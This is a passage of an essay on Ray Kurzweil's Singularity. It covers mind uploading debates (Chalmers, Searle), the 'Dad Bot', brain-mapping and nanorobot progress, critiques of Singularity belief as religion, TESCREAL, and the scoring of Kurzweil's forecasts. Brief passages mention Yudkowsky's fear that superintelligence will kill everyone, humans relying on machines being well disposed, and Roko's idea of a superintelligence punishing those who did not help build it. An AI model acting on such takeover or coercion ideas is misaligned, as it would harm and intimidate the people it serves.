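### From pills to the universe

The first step is to stay alive long enough for the others. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* reports that Kurzweil takes 80 pills a day in the hope of reaching "longevity escape velocity", when medicine adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy each year. Kurzweil has said that diligent people will reach it by about 2030. They could still die in accidents. If that risk stayed at one in 2,000 per year, people who never aged would live for 2,000 years on average.

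Kurzweil expects nanorobots to come next, machines small enough to travel in the blood. Some would repair tissue molecule by molecule and reverse ageing. Others would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to remote computers, so that people could think partly in the cloud. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him calling this route noninvasive. On Science Friday, he explained the Singularity as the ability to shift awareness between the brain and the cloud.

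Uploading would protect people against fatal accidents. Nanorobots would record the details of a brain, and a computer would run the copy or store it as a backup. Finally, intelligence would spread beyond Earth in what Kurzweil calls the sixth epoch of evolution, when "the universe wakes up". Swarms of self-copying nanorobots would travel to other planetary systems and turn their matter into computers.

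The early steps don't require a special theory of what a person is, because someone kept alive for 200 years by drugs still has the same body and brain. Uploading is different because the body and brain may no longer exist.

### The person as a pattern

Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist", someone who regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality. In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) argued that he could not be the matter in his body, because the body replaces its molecules within weeks. He compared himself to the shape water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream. The shape can last for years even though the water is always changing.

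He overstated the turnover, since most neurons in the cortex keep the same DNA for life. But his argument only requires that people survive having most of their matter replaced, and they plainly do. If a person is a pattern, a computer could in principle carry that pattern as well as a brain can. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil compared information in a mind to a picture file, which looks the same on a floppy disk and a flash drive. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that a picture file, unlike a person, has no experiences that could be lost.

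### Replacing a brain a little at a time

David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks first whether an upload would be conscious, and then whether it would be the same person as the original.

On consciousness, he asks readers to imagine a tiny device that attaches to one neuron, learns to respond to every signal exactly as the neuron does, and then takes its place. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the rest of the brain carries on unchanged. More devices are added until they have replaced every neuron. At every stage the person behaves normally and says she is conscious.

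There are three things that could happen to her consciousness:

- It could vanish suddenly. Then there must be one neuron, or one part of a neuron, whose replacement turns a fully conscious person into an empty shell. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.
- It could fade. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Her reasoning would be in perfect order, yet she would be badly wrong about her own experience.
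- It could stay. Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible, and concludes that a complete upload would be conscious too.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain are blind but insist they can see. Doctors can detect the damage in those patients, though, while the person in the example would pass every test. The argument also assumes that a device can copy everything relevant that a neuron does. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument fails if some of this can't be computed.

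A similar argument applies to identity. If engineers replaced 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, it is hard to believe that any single month's work would kill him. If he survived each month, he would survive all hundred, and the final system, which would contain no neurons, would still be Dave.

Philosophers distrust arguments of this form because removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap of sand, yet removing enough grains does. Survival might also come in degrees, so Dave could die gradually without any single month's changes killing him. Chalmers replies that, in that case, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be gradually killing all of us.

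### If the original is still there

Suppose engineers scan Dave's brain without damaging it and start the upload while he sleeps. In the morning there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave wakes up in Dave's bed with Dave's body, and most people would say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

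Kurzweil raised the same objection against himself. He imagined someone waking him to say that his copy was running well and nobody needed his old body any more, and thought he might "beg to differ". He also saw that if being copied and destroyed would be the end of him, gradual replacement would be too, because both end with a new system and no old one. Yet his body is already gradually replacing itself, and he left the question open.

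A believer in uploading has several possible replies. One is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to him. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were dead, so whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers prefers a reply based on the work of the British philosopher Derek Parfit. On that view, Dave splits like an amoeba, and he survives in both results in the sense that matters, though neither is strictly identical to him and it remains unclear which of them owns his house.

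A pessimist can answer the gradual argument by saying that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace its planks one by one, but an exact replica built elsewhere is a new ship. On this view, Dave could survive slow replacement but not a scan.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and he would gladly choose it over an increasingly slow biological life. He leans towards optimism about uploading that scans and destroys the brain, but would hesitate before undergoing it. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which he cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die. When the survey's organisers asked about uploading in 2020, about 27 per cent answered that the person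 would survive and 54 per cent that the person would die.

Kurzweil's backups are copies, so they depend on the less certain kind of survival. If the pessimists are right, restoring a backup after a fatal accident would not save the person who died, though it would comfort the family.

### Searle's pizza

The American philosopher John Searle questioned whether an upload would have a mind at all. In his review of Kurzweil's 1999 book for The New York Review of Books, he granted, for the sake of argument, every forecast about the power of computers, but still thought that nobody could move into a computer.

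Searle argued that Kurzweil had confused simulating something with duplicating it. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to think a simulated brain would be conscious. He also adapted his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room, to chess. A man who doesn't know chess sits in a room, receives symbols he doesn't understand, and uses a rule book to work out which symbols to pass out. The symbols stand for positions and moves, so people outside think he plays well. He still doesn't understand chess, and Searle argued that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either.

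Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to keep. Kurzweil pointed out that he himself understands English even though none of his neurons do. He added that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and that he was similarly proposing an artificial brain with the same causal powers as a natural one.

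Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous, since a pocket calculator gives the same answers as a person doing arithmetic but has none of the person's thoughts. He accepted that an artificial brain made without neurons could be conscious if it duplicated whatever in the brain causes consciousness, but denied that running a program could guarantee this.

The pizza example works because digestion consists of chemical changes to food, which a simulated stomach doesn't make. But a simulated calculator really does add, so the disagreement is about whether thinking is more like digestion or calculation. Chalmers argues that consciousness depends only on how a system is organised, in which case a good enough simulation would have it. Searle's view has the strange consequence that a patient's consciousness might shrink as surgeons gradually replaced her brain with silicon chips,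 even though her behaviour stayed the same. He had accepted this possibility in a 1992 book. Chalmers finds such fading hard to take seriously, though nobody has shown it to be impossible.

Searle's objection also applies more strongly to some versions of uploading than to others. Chips inside the skull would have to send real electrical and chemical signals to the remaining neurons, so they might preserve the brain's causal powers. In his view, an upload that exists only as software, which is what Kurzweil wants people to become, would not preserve them.

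### A father made from letters

Kurzweil's father Fredric, a conductor and music teacher who had fled Austria in 1938, died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes his plan for an AI to combine these with DNA from Fredric's grave and with memories that nanorobots would collect from the brains of Kurzweil and others who knew Fredric. The AI would then produce a program that behaved as Fredric would have.

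Kurzweil has already built a simple version, the "Dad Bot", by giving his father's writings to a large language model. The program answers a question by finding the best reply that his father wrote. One of its replies to Kurzweil was that the meaning of life was love. Becker thought its answers looked like a generic chatbot's.

The full reconstruction would need far more information than the boxes contain. If each box held 2,500 sheets and every sheet were full of text, the collection would come to about 3 billion bits. Kurzweil estimates the memory capacity of a human brain at about 10 trillion bits, over 3,000 times as much. DNA wouldn't supply the missing information, because it contains nothing Fredric learned, and an identical twin with the same DNA would be a different man. Kurzweil's memories record only how his father seemed to him. Many different inner lives would fit all this evidence,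 so the AI would have to invent whatever the records left out.

People who knew Fredric could not detect most of the details the AI invented. They could compare the program only with their memories of him, which the AI would have used to build it. A convincing conversation would therefore show only that the program matched the evidence about him.

Chalmers is more hopeful about reconstruction from records in general. He thinks a superintelligence with brain scans and extensive video might come close to rebuilding the organisation of someone's mind. He says people will probably judge the result as they judge other uploads. An optimist could see the person as waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would call the result a copy. Few people who died in 1970 left brain scans or hours of video, so even an optimist about uploading could reasonably doubt that anyone will get Fredric back.

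Kurzweil admits that one can argue the re-creation would not be his father, but he claims it would be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived. That may be true, because fifty more years would have changed him. But a living Fredric aged over a hundred would still have been Kurzweil's father, so resemblance to the man he was in 1970 is a poor test of who somebody is.

### What scientists can map and build

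The largest brain maps show how far away uploading is. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the connections between neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of the same volume of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million synapses. The MICrONS researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the neurons' activity with their connections.

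A whole human brain is more than a million cubic millimetres. The Harvard map takes up 1.4 million gigabytes, so a complete map at the same resolution would need over a trillion. Storage may well become cheap enough. A harder problem is that these maps are made from dead tissue, cut into thousands of slices, and mostly show shape and wiring. They reveal little about which genes each cell is using, which channels control its electrical behaviour, or how hormones and other chemicals change it from moment to moment. The neurobiologist Michael Hendricks told Becker that neurons are "not just generic widgets", and that nobody knows how much of this detail an upload would need.

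A brain's wiring explains some of what it does. In 2024, a simulation based on the fruit fly's wiring diagram correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar and begins to feed. But biologists have had the wiring diagram of a small worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and decades later they were still working on a simulation that behaves like the worm.

The missing detail also affects the timetable. According to Becker, a 2008 study that Bostrom co-wrote suggested that simulating a brain could easily take ten million times more computing power than Kurzweil's highest estimate. If computing power for a given price doubles every two years, the roughly 23 extra doublings would take about 46 years, and most of today's adults would die before then.

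Kurzweil had expected nanorobots to scan living brains from the inside in the 2020s. Becker reports that in 2024 noninvasive scans of living people were not noticeably sharper than in 2000, and still could not show even hundreds of synapses. Kurzweil blamed safety concerns for the slow progress of brain interfaces, and suggested engineers could soon test them on simulated brains instead. But building an accurate simulated brain would require the scans those devices are supposed to provide.

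Brain interfaces have nevertheless become useful. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a paralysed man in January 2024, and he used it to move a cursor and play chess. That year, a team in California published results from a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. These devices read signals for movements that a person intends to make, but they don't give the brain extra memory or thinking power. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes and the California team's had 256, while the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons.

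Medical nanorobots are at an even earlier stage. In 2018 researchers treated mice with tubes of folded DNA that opened inside a tumour and released a protein to clot its blood supply. In 2025 engineers in Zurich used magnets to steer a drug capsule through the blood vessels of pigs, but the capsule was far too large to enter a capillary. Neither device carried a computer or could repair a cell.

The idea behind Kurzweil's nanorobots comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in 1986 that machines could build almost anything by positioning molecules precisely. In a 2003 debate with Drexler, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as desired, any more than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. Drexler's best evidence is that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins,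 but these work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for artificial molecular machines, told Becker that shrinking the gears and arms of ordinary factories would never work, though he did expect doctors to use molecular machines eventually.

### Whether anyone should want it

Becker's main moral objection is to the last step, the awakening of the universe. He calls this a euphemism for destroying it, since it would mean taking apart planets and stars for computing power. Kurzweil had suggested that 0.01 per cent of the universe's matter and energy would be enough, but Becker doesn't trust this restraint from a writer who also speaks of saturating the universe with intelligence. How serious the loss would be depends on whether a lifeless galaxy has value when nobody is there to see it, and many people would say it has little. Becker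 also asks who would have the right to decide for everyone, a question that arises whether or not such a galaxy has value.

Hendricks raises a nearer problem, which is that engineers would have to get uploading wrong many times before they got it right. Even a small mismatch between signals from the eyes and ears makes people seasick, and a badly made upload could suffer far worse before somebody switched it off. Searle could dismiss this worry because he thinks a program feels nothing, but anyone who hopes to live as an upload has to take it seriously.

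Sarosiek fears that only the rich could afford extra intelligence, and that linking brains to computers would let companies and governments read or even alter people's thoughts. These risks would exist even if the technology worked as promised. Kurzweil tends to treat such concerns as problems for further innovation to solve, but that would be little comfort to people whose employers could already read their thoughts.

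She also argues that limits give life its meaning. Living things value what sustains them and fear what threatens them because they can be hurt and will die. She thinks an immortal being could process information forever, but nothing would matter to it. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal who never changed would run out of reasons to go on, and that one who changed enough might become somebody else. Vinge later illustrated this dilemma with the looping tape.

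Transhumanists answer that most people don't want to die at any particular time if they are healthy and enjoying life. In a fable that Bostrom published in 2005, a dragon eats thousands of people every day, and wise men say that this gives life its proper shape. The king's adviser on morality still argues this after engineers show they could kill the dragon, but the king backs the engineers' plan. Kurzweil adds that people would live as long as they wanted, not necessarily forever.

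Sarosiek's argument is strongest against a life that cannot end. It gives no reason to prefer 80 years to 800, since both are finite. A very long life would still contain loss, because friends could leave and choosing one career or marriage would mean giving up others. Williams's objection is harder to answer, but it applies to ordinary lives too. A woman of eighty may share few interests with the girl she was at eight, but she is usually glad to have lived the years between.

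### Superintelligence without the merger

Someone can expect superintelligence without accepting any of this. A machine could outperform people at every intellectual task without being conscious or containing anything that had once been human. Searle could consistently accept Kurzweil's computing forecasts and reject uploading. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence and fears that it will kill everyone, and Tom could share that expectation without agreeing to have his brain scanned. Conversely, someone might want medicine to end ageing and have no interest in intelligent machines.

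Supporters who count on merging also depend on the order of events. Kurzweil expects machines to match people by 2029 but the merger to be complete only by 2045, so on his timetable people would live for sixteen years alongside machines at least as capable as themselves. AI has advanced much faster than brain scanning or nanorobots, so the wait could be much longer. Until the merger, people would have to rely on the machines being well disposed towards them. Good left the problem of ensuring this unsolved, and Vinge thought nobody could solve it.

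## 2008 to 2025: the charge that belief in the Singularity is a religion

Promises to grant eternal life and restore dead fathers remind many people of religion. In *Singing the Singularity*, Treder (2009) noted that mockers called the Singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds", after the belief that Christ will suddenly carry the faithful up to heaven. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod had used a version of the joke in 1998.

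People who call the Singularity a religion may mean that the idea grew out of Christianity, that it has the form of a religion, or that its believers would keep believing whatever happened. A forecast can come true even if it grew out of Christianity and has the form of a religion. But if no possible event could count against it, people can't learn anything from it about what will happen.

### From medieval monasteries to the Omega Point

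The American historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced Western enthusiasm for machines to the Middle Ages, when Benedictine monks took up watermills, clocks and forges. Writers such as John Scotus Erigena and Hugh of St Victor taught that such work could restore humanity's lost likeness to God, according to In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*. Noble thought this gave the practical crafts a dignity they had lacked in the ancient world, the Los Angeles Times' *Of God and the Machine* reports. He found the same hope in work on nuclear weapons, space travel and genetic engineering, and called his chapter on AI "The Immortal Mind".

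Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that Noble may have reversed cause and effect. In its account, people wanted the machines anyway, but in a Christian culture they had to show that true religion approved, or others might suspect them of worldliness or even magic. Chinese engineers built elaborate water-driven clocks in the eleventh century without any thought of Adam, which supports this view. But a sermon praising a watermill would read much the same whether faith had inspired the mill or was only used to justify it.

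The influence is easier to trace in the twentieth century. In *Appendix L* to his book on human enhancement, the historian Michael Bess compares Kurzweil with the German philosopher Hegel and with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and fossil hunter. All three saw the history of the cosmos as growth towards a goal. Teilhard called the goal the Omega Point and identified it with Christ. Julian Huxley, the English biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. The physicist Frank Tipler later borrowed the term Omega Point for his theory that computers at the end of time will resurrect everyone who ever lived.

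Belief in the Singularity may also have ancestors outside Christianity. Meridian Magazine's *Can we become immortal and superintelligent by uploading our brains to supercomputers* quotes the British philosopher John Gray, who compares Kurzweil's virtual afterlife to the Summerland of the spiritualists and to the Russian writer Maxim Gorky's fantasy that humans would evolve into pure thought. The religious ancestry fits the promise of eternal life much better than it fits the intelligence explosion, because Good's argument about machines that design better machines has no obvious debt to Christianity, spiritualism or Gorky.

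Even where belief in the Singularity has religious origins, they don't show that it is false. Johannes Kepler looked for God's plan in the orbits of the planets, and his laws of planetary motion hold whether or not one believes in God.

Ancestry could still be a reason for caution, because people who badly want something to be true may judge the evidence generously. Proudfoot (2016), in *Heavenly Computation*, describes a growing genre that blends computer science with the philosophy of religion and includes Moravec and Kurzweil among its writers. Elsewhere she drew on a psychological theory that people cling to comforting beliefs when something reminds them of death. She accepted that this refutes the Singularity no more than it refutes traditional religion. The theory is also in some doubt, since researchers in 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of its best-known experiments.

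Forecasts offer another way to test the suspicion. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly suggested that believers tend to expect the Singularity shortly before their own deaths, as they would if they chose dates to suit their hopes. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a collection of predictions about human-level AI and did not find it. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions. This clustering suggests that the forecasts are unreliable, but it looks more like a result of guesswork than of fear of death.

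### A prophet, a date and a new body

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, has described the resemblance in most detail. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) named three elements of early Jewish and Christian visions of the end. Believers felt out of place in the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies in which to live there. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the human body keeps people slow, forgetful and mortal, cyberspace replaces heaven, and uploading provides the new body. Evolution replaces God as the guarantee that all this will happen.

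Other versions of the idea fit the comparison poorly. Good did not promise people new bodies, and Vinge gave a range of dates but no assurance of salvation. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, counts the engineer Kevin Warwick among the movement's authors, but Warwick expected people to keep their bodies and add computers to them. Even in Kurzweil's version, nobody judges the dead, and people who don't believe in the Singularity can also live forever.

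The closest parallel to hell in Singularity belief came from a 2010 post on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky had founded. A user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and few readers seem to have believed the idea. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) parodies this kind of reasoning with a steam engine that will one day travel through time, abolish death and know who had supported research into steam.

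Geraci used Japan to show that a different religious background can produce different hopes. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, so a robot can have a spirit without anyone moving a human mind into it. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed ceremonies and workers brought flowers. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one country, and Geraci wanted much more data.

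Whether belief in the Singularity counts as a religion depends on the definition. Geraci borrows one from the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism fits this definition, but the campaign for animal rights and much science fiction probably do too. Calling something a religion in this sense doesn't imply that its believers are mistaken, and Geraci leaves open whether the predictions are plausible.

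Even if belief in the Singularity resembles a religion, that is weak evidence that the belief is wrong. Campaigns against smoking also warn people of death, tell them to change their lives and promise them extra years, and they are right that smoking kills.

Both sides can quote Kurzweil. In his 2005 book he acknowledged the similarities to religion but denied that he had been looking for a substitute for traditional faith. He said he had begun studying trends to time his inventions well. But in a conversation with Bill Gates in the same book, Kurzweil says that people need a new religion. Gates asks whether it has a God, and Kurzweil answers that it doesn't yet but will, once intelligence has filled the universe. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein recalls that the humanist rabbi Sherwin Wine used to joke similarly that he had always said there was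 no God, but had never said there wouldn't be one in the future.

Yudkowsky's circle rejected the comparison. Yudkowsky had already insisted in his Principles that the Singularity was a matter of engineering, not prophecy. When Treder pointed out the parallels with Christians who await Christ's thousand-year reign, a supporter of the Singularity Institute replied that he knew of nobody in its circle who took a good outcome for granted. Another commenter answered that thousands of times more people had got the idea from Kurzweil than from the institute's discussions, which could be true even if the supporter was right about the institute's circle.

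For some people the idea does replace a lost faith. In *God in the Machine*, published in The Guardian, the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn describes how Kurzweil's work drew her in after she lost her evangelical Christian faith. She found that most transhumanists were atheists, and that many thought they were carrying on the work of the Enlightenment.

### What could count against it

The science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity a cult in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* (2010). He had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, which he described as a revival meeting. But he argued that the evidence contradicted Kurzweil. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome was announced, doctors had gained little from it, and neuroscientists kept finding new complexity in the brain. Although he called the Singularity a cult, Horgan was treating it as a bad forecast,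 since evidence can only contradict a claim that could be wrong. His examples count more against living forever than against AI, because AI developers did not wait for anyone to understand the brain.

Some critics have made bad forecasts too. The Raw Story article said in 2018 that belief in even mildly human-like AI required "considerable delusion". By 2023, millions of people were talking with chatbots.

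In a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann identified a subtler fault in arguments that begin with an "if" and end with a demand for immediate attention. A writer supposes that machines might surpass human intelligence, and a sentence later explains what everyone must do about it, as though it were certain. Nordmann also wrote against the Singularity in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. According to Geraci, most contributors to that issue accepted that a computer could in principle equal the brain but thought this was centuries away.

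The kind of argument Nordmann describes can be wrong, and readers may act on it before anyone has given reasons to think the event is likely. A writer can avoid this by stating how likely the event is. An unlikely disaster may still deserve attention if it is bad enough, which is why people insure their houses.

Bess argues that grand stories about the destiny of the universe are "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", because checking one would require standing outside history and seeing all of it. He is right about destiny, but Kurzweil also gave numbers, and Bess shows how to test them. Kurzweil had suggested that technology would match the progress of the entire twentieth century in fourteen years, and then again in seven. Bess kept halving the time and found that in less than thirty years, a century's worth of progress would take about eight hours. People would notice whether that had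 happened. Bess blames exponential growth for the absurd result, but intervals that keep halving make the growth hyperbolic.

The versions of the Singularity differ a great deal in how easily anyone could show them to be wrong:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence will arrive by a stated year | The year passes without it |
| The computing power that a dollar buys will keep rising exponentially | The rise slows down and stays slow |
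| Machines that can design better machines will set off an explosion | Such machines exist, but each gain is smaller than the last |
| Human-level AI will arrive within centuries unless something prevents it | Very little that anyone now alive could observe |
| An exact copy of a person's mind is that person | No behavioural test, because the copy would act the same either way |
| The universe is destined to wake up | Nothing |

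The claims about copies and destiny have the fault critics complain of, and Chalmers's claim about human-level AI comes close to it. This doesn't make the claims false, and philosophers can still argue about whether a copy would be the same person, but supporters cannot present the answer as a scientific result.

Believers can also rescue a testable claim by changing it after it fails. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some concluded that Miller's date was correct but the event had happened in heaven, where nobody could check. Their movement became the Seventh-day Adventist Church. A believer in the Singularity would be doing the same thing by announcing in 2046 that it had happened on schedule but nobody had noticed.

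### Churches with and without a God

A few people have welcomed the religious label. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, set up a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015. Its stated purpose was to promote and worship "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". He expected machines to take charge eventually, and hoped they would treat humans as respected elders. The church had no building or regular services. Levandowski closed it in 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights organisation. He announced its return in 2023 and said a couple of thousand people were involved.

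The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt and her wife Bina founded Terasem in 2004. It holds that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. People can join without giving up another religion. Its followers store their writings, pictures and personal details in "mindfiles", from which future software may rebuild them, much as Kurzweil hopes to rebuild his father. Tens of thousands of people have opened mindfile accounts, but that doesn't make them members, and the religious community appears to be far smaller.

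The Mormon Transhumanist Association began in Utah in 2006 and has roughly a thousand members. It is not a church, and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints does not sponsor it. Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, disliked being taken for a Singularitarian. The association teaches that science and technology are among the means God has provided for people to become like him, and that these means may include resurrection. The idea suits Mormons better than most Christians, because their church already teaches that humans can become like God. Other Mormons are warier. Meridian Magazine reports that Samuel Brown, a physician and scholar of the faith, has concerns about using technology to enhance the body.

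Such groups are too small to show what most believers in the Singularity think. Singularity University, which offered courses rather than religious services, received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

Established religious bodies have mostly treated the new hopes as a rival. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on AI. It described AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, and warned that putting a human creation in God's place was idolatry. It added that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak. In 2026 the International Theological Commission, a group of Catholic theologians who advise the Vatican, discussed transhumanism in *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, contrasting the wish to escape human limits with the Christian belief that life is a gift.

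Protestant writers had raised similar objections earlier. DeLashmutt, in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, criticised Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler for giving technology ultimate significance. Mladin, in *AI and the Afterlife*, a report for the British Christian think tank Theos, found that information technology had taken over many questions that once belonged to theology. These Christians object to the Singularity because they think it offers the wrong salvation, not because it is religious, so an atheist critic could not make the same objection.

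### Gebru and Torres on eugenics and present harms

The most political form of the charge comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through space and remake it. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to the community that grew up around LessWrong. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future.

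In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism a secular religion invented by atheists who missed the meaning and hope of the old ones. In Torres's account, AGI takes the place of God, and becomes a demon if it turns on its makers. In a paper published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres set out to discover why AGI had become a dominant goal, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They concluded that the values behind that goal descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

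*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their evidence, which comes from the movement's own writings, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics. Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Members of the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence in the 1990s, and in one message Bostrom made a racist claim of this kind. He apologised in 2023, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim. A former effective altruist reported that the movement's leaders had tested a scoring system that took points away from people with an IQ below 120.

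Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists the funding that Gebru and Torres also traced, including more than $1.6 million from Peter Thiel to the Singularity Institute. After the 2010 Singularity Summit, the founders of the AI company DeepMind approached Thiel at his mansion and secured early funding from him.

Gebru and Torres end their evidence with present harms. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. The organisation behind LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images for training AI, withdrew it after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, then took down the public demonstration after three days because it produced authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru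 and Torres argue that engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because there is no defined job to test it against.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that the term “TESCREAL” can help outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay costs lives, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose views would look nearly identical to a medieval peasant, but objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933.

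James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the acronym leaves out left-wing futurists, who have wanted similar technologies for everyone since the 1920s. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, but say that the ideologies still drive the race. Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to" more than one of the seven. That definition covers people who want opposite things, so you can't infer from the label what a particular person wants done about AI.

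The link to eugenics is partly another argument from ancestry. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and people who use correlation are not endorsing his views on breeding. Choosing a treatment for oneself is different from the forced sterilisations that California carried out for seventy years. Gebru and Torres answer that the old attitudes to race and intelligence persist in the movement today. Where they can show this, it is a good reason not to let the people who hold those attitudes decide what counts as a better human being, but it doesn't affect whether machines could improve themselves.

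Their account of the money is most convincing for the years around 2010, when few ordinary investors expected AGI to be profitable. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and by the 2020s profit alone could have kept the race going. The harms, such as paying workers $1.32 an hour, do not depend on the employer's ideology.

The argument about testing doesn't depend on the history either. Developers can test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone to make a weapon, but they can't test every use that millions of people will find for it. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems with a defined purpose. Someone could agree with them and still expect other engineers to build a superintelligence.

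## 2009 to 2026: Kurzweil's dated forecasts and how they turned out

People who cannot judge the law of accelerating returns for themselves may reasonably look at Kurzweil's record as a forecaster instead. Peter Diamandis, who set up Singularity University with him, has called his 86 per cent accuracy "stunning". Kurzweil calculated that figure himself in 2010, by marking the forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book also described life in 2019, 2029 and 2099.

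Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 most people would use portable computers, often worn in clothes and jewellery, and download their books, music and films over wireless networks. They would dictate most of their text rather than type it. Telephones would translate foreign languages, cars would steer themselves along intelligent roads, and pilotless aircraft would dominate warfare. He expected that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in that year's money would match the human brain. Computers would be hidden in walls, furniture and bodies. Phone calls would include three-dimensional images so realistic that the caller seemed to be in the room. Remote touch would be so convincing that people would often prefer virtual sex even when their partner was nearby.

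### Marking the forecasts

Kurzweil's first score was even higher. In January 2010 Michael Anissimov listed seven forecasts for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, and that 102 were correct or would be within a few years, according to the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 forecasts and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the forecast to come true in the next year or two, so nearly a tenth of the forecasts he counted as successes had not yet come true.

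Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who had studied predictions of AI with Kaj Sotala, wanted a more independent score. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* lists their instructions. They were to allow Kurzweil two extra years, to the end of 2011, and not mark down forecasts that now seemed obvious, but they were not to give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was vague. A second group, on a volunteering website, marked the same forecasts more harshly.

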